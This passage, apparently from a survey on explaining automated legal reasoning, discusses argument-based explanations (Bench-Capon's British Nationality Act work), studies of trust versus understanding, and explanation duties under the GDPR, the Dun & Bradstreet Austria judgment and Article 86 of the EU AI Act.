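Generated text still depends on the names the encoder chose. If a condition called "unlawful" only means that there is no consent form, the text will repeat the misleading name. Subtle differences between formulas are also hard to see in generated text. Accurately translated, the two formulas would read "if the processing was unlawful, the company must erase the data" and "it must be the case that, if the processing is lawful, the company keeps the data". Few compliance officers would guess how much depends on the word order. A lawyer who reviews the text should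 therefore also see what the program concludes in a few sample cases.

### Do explanations expose errors or hide them?

Bench-Capon and colleagues argue that a full proof trace is particularly useful to people building a set of rules, because it helps them find incorrect ones, but that it serves end users badly. The trace for an 80-year-old called John would include the facts that he is a man, that he is 80, that 80 is more than 70 and that the program can't show he is Tibetan. Most people would be content to hear that he is 80. In the tax variant, though, the officer most needs the line about what the program can't show.

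Some errors are easier to find than others, even in a full trace. A wrong rule that contributed to the conclusion appears in the proof, where someone who knows the law can object to it. A rule that nobody encoded doesn't appear, and neither does a fact that no rule uses, such as the abuse in the homicide case. Readers can find these gaps only if they know what to look for.

There is little evidence on how often people notice a faulty rule when they read an explanation. The 1991 paper supports its view with examples, not an experiment. Cristani and colleagues' participants corrected most of their errors almost immediately, but they had found those errors through wrong outcomes in the scenarios, not through the proofs. The shopping robot's ratings in Kasenberg and colleagues' study don't show whether readers would have noticed a faulty rule. None of these studies measured whether explanations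 lead people to catch more errors or to accept more wrong answers.

The second possibility is a real worry when a language model is allowed to add premises until a proof succeeds. A note that a prover has checked the reasoning would probably convince the officer more than a bare verdict. In Cristani and colleagues' method, encoders compare the program's decision with the one they would have made themselves. The officer could take a similar precaution by writing down her own answer before she opens the explanation, so that she at least notices when the two disagree.

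## What do readers and the law require of an explanation?

Early expert systems explained a conclusion by listing the rules and facts that proved it. The style goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program whose users complained of inadequate answers to their questions. In 1985 a team at Imperial College London turned much of the British Nationality Act into a program that explained its conclusions in the same way. Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton (1993), in *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, objected that such programs return a proof, which treats its premises alike, when the user needs an argument, which shows what each premise is for.

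### Marking the role of each premise

Their example is Danny, who was born in the UK on 8 April 1973 and applied to register as a British citizen on 23 August 1985. A conventional program gives two premises for his citizenship: he was entitled to register, and he applied on that date. If the user asks how he was entitled, it lists three facts: he was born in the UK, he was at least ten, and he had complied with a limit on absences. If the user asks about his age, it lists his date of birth, today's date (8 September 1991), the sum 1983 = 1973 + 10, and the fact that today is later than 8 April 1983.

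The proof needs all of this, but the reader has to work out which parts matter. The improved version uses the same kind of role labels as the rule about men over 70. The program arranges the labelled conditions according to a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and the user explores them by choosing short questions:

| Question | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Data | Danny applied on 23 August 1985 |
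| So? | Rule | Anyone who applies becomes a citizen on the date of the application |
| Presupposing? | Precondition | Danny was entitled to register |
| Unless? | Exception to the entitlement | Long absences from the UK, which Danny did not have |

This shows why Danny became a citizen on that day. The sum no longer appears because the programmer labelled it as a technical step.

But leaving out details can also hide an error. The printed rule checks whether Danny is ten *today*, although the Act requires applicants to be ten when they apply. Danny was twelve, so the answer about his age is right. But under this rule, a child who applied at five would, once she turned ten, count as having been a citizen since she was five. A reader could spot the error from today's date, which Bench-Capon and colleagues list among the details that a user doesn't need.

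The labels help with exceptions in the erasure case. In the 1991 version of the method, Bench-Capon and colleagues generate three sentences, which give the data, the rule, and the exceptions that don't apply, in that order. If the encoder marks "not tax records" as an exception, the officer would read: "The company must erase the data because it processed them unlawfully. A company must erase data that it processed unlawfully. These are not tax records." This explanation includes the fact about tax records, which a minimal set of premises would leave out.

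The 1993 paper also improves the way a program explains a negative conclusion. A logic program usually concludes that Mario was not born in the UK because it can't show that he was, but a better explanation is that he was born in Italy. Likewise, "these are marketing data" is a much better reason for ignoring the tax rule than "nobody has entered any tax records".

Assigning the roles takes judgement. The programmers often had to relabel a condition after writing more rules, and they stretched one label to cover preconditions such as Danny's entitlement. They also left some legal questions to the user, such as whether a parent is "settled" in the UK, so the program can't explain those answers. They judged the new explanations better by comparing the two versions themselves, and they report no test with users.

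### Understanding and persuasion

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether people understand deontic explanations or can use them to challenge a wrong decision. The nearest study, by Kasenberg and colleagues, relied on readers' ratings of the shopping robot's explanations. Such ratings can't separate understanding from persuasion, because a fluent explanation of a wrong decision might score well on both.

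The same difficulty affects *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022), a study of 138 people with a legal background. About two-thirds belonged to key groups such as judges, lawyers and legal scholars. Participants saw a model's predicted decision about a lease, then an explanation from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. Their confidence in the prediction rose after they read the explanation. They also found counterfactual cases useful, and judges gave the highest ratings on every question. Greater confidence is welcome if the prediction is right, but the study did not test whether participants could tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

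Trust can rise without any clear gain in understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) gave 213 people explanations as rules, ordinary language or visuals. The task was Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials, and was unrelated to law. Overall trust rose significantly with every format, and the formats did not differ significantly from one another (p = .26). But scores for how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not rise as consistently. This is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that an argument graph will persuade readers more than a list of rules, though it doesn't show that the two would be equally easy to understand.

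People's own ratings of their understanding are also unreliable. In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people questioned an automated decision-making system and rated their understanding before and after hearing the answers. Before any explanation, only four said they did not understand the system well. Participants also meant different things by a high level of understanding.

A better measure is to test understanding directly. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a healthcare study designed for 100 members of the public and at least 50 medical students, asked participants which of four descriptions of an explanation was correct. It recorded their own sense of understanding and their trust separately. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) adds a useful comparison group that received no explanation. (BDI agents choose actions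 based on beliefs, desires and intentions.) All participants rated their trust in the system, and those who received an explanation also rated its quality. Everyone then compared full explanations with contrastive ones in six scenarios.

A study of deontic explanations could combine these designs. Each reader would get a verdict on the erasure case, either with no explanation or with an extracted proof, an argument with labelled roles, or a dialogue. Some of the verdicts would rest on a planted mistake, such as a keeping rule with its condition removed. Readers would then predict what the company must do if one fact changed, and decide whether to contest the verdict and on what ground. If an explanation made readers accept more of the correct verdicts and also more of the faulty ones, it would have persuaded them without helping them understand.

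### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

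The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified what this means in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused CK the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little except that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Viennese court that referred the case also saw clear indications that the agency's information was wrong, because the score it disclosed showed her to have very good credit.

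In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated credit assessment worked and of its result in her case. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The right exists because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't know what led to it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one way to meet the requirement is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

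How much of this applies to the erasure case depends on who decides. If the program advises the officer and she makes a real decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, because the decision isn't solely automated. If the program itself rejects a customer's request for erasure, the refusal arguably has a legal effect on the customer, which would bring it under Article 22. In either case, if the request is refused, Article 12(4) of the GDPR requires the company to tell the customer why.

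### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a right to explanation that also covers decisions made by people. Article 86, as quoted in *EU AI Act*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

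The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that amendments published in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026. Article 86 therefore formally applies, but people probably can't rely on it in practice until December 2027.

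Even then, it may not apply to older systems. Under the amendments the European Union adopted, the Act covers high-risk systems in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A normative reasoner can fall under the Act even if it involves no machine learning, because the amended Act's list of AI technologies includes symbolic AI and expert systems. Whether Article 86 applies depends on how the reasoner is used. It likely applies to a program that helps to decide who receives a welfare benefit, since Annex III covers access to essential services, but probably not to one that determines whether a company should erase its marketing data.

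### Which explanations would be enough?

No court has ruled on whether a premise set or an argument graph meets these duties. Taking the judgment's criteria one by one, the four main kinds of explanation compare roughly as follows:

| The person needs to know | Premise set | Proof | Argument graph | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data counted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the point comes up |
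| How the program used them | No | Yes | Yes, for both sides | Yes, for the arguments raised |
| What different data would change | No | No | Only in part | Only with "what if" questions |
| All this in concise form | Usually | Only if the proof is short | Rarely | Each reply is short |

A less obvious weakness of a premise set is that its reasons, though sufficient for the conclusion, may not be the ones the program used if a separate search found them. For example, a rule engine may reject a customer's request because of a tax rule, while the search finds a rule about pending lawsuits that would also justify the rejection. The customer then receives a valid reason for the refusal but not the procedure actually applied. A proof extracted from the engine's own record avoids this problem.

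None of the four reliably shows how different data would change the decision, but a program can find this out by changing a fact and running again. In the tax variant, the customer could read: "We are keeping your data because they are tax records. If they were not, we would have to erase them, because we processed them unlawfully." This explanation is short, identifies the decisive fact, includes the overridden norm and gives her something to contest.

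But changing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose tax law and a pending lawsuit each require the company to keep the data. Removing either one leaves the result unchanged, so a customer who saw only these two tests might conclude that neither mattered. The program would also have to test removing both at once.

All four fall short of Article 86 because they explain how the program reached its conclusion but not what the officer did with it. If she overrode the program, or followed it without reading the file, someone has to add that to the explanation.

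### Trade secrets and long proofs

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to disclose more because of a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

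Statutes are public, so a company could hardly claim the erasure rule as a secret. It might claim its priorities between norms, its numerical weights or its thresholds for classifying people. These often decide the case, and withholding them could leave the customer with nothing to contest. Explanations that cite precedents could also disclose another customer's information, because the precedent may be that customer's file. Dialogues are harder to approve for disclosure in advance than fixed texts, since each challenge can bring up another norm.

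The person and the authority also need different documents. In CK's case, the Viennese court's expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the result could be checked. This material would be useful to an auditor, but the CJEU's reasoning implies that the formula alone would not give CK an intelligible explanation. Similarly, an authority can rerun a machine-checked proof and compare it with the text the customer received, but the customer needs the few steps that affected her.

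Choosing those steps is the hard part when a proof is long, such as when a duty to erase depends on ruling out every exception in the GDPR. Bench-Capon's "unless?" is a compromise in which the first answer gives the decisive facts and the reader can ask for the exceptions. This works if she knows that exceptions exist. A safer first answer would name the exceptions the program considered, such as tax records, legal claims and freedom of expression, and let her request the reasoning about each.
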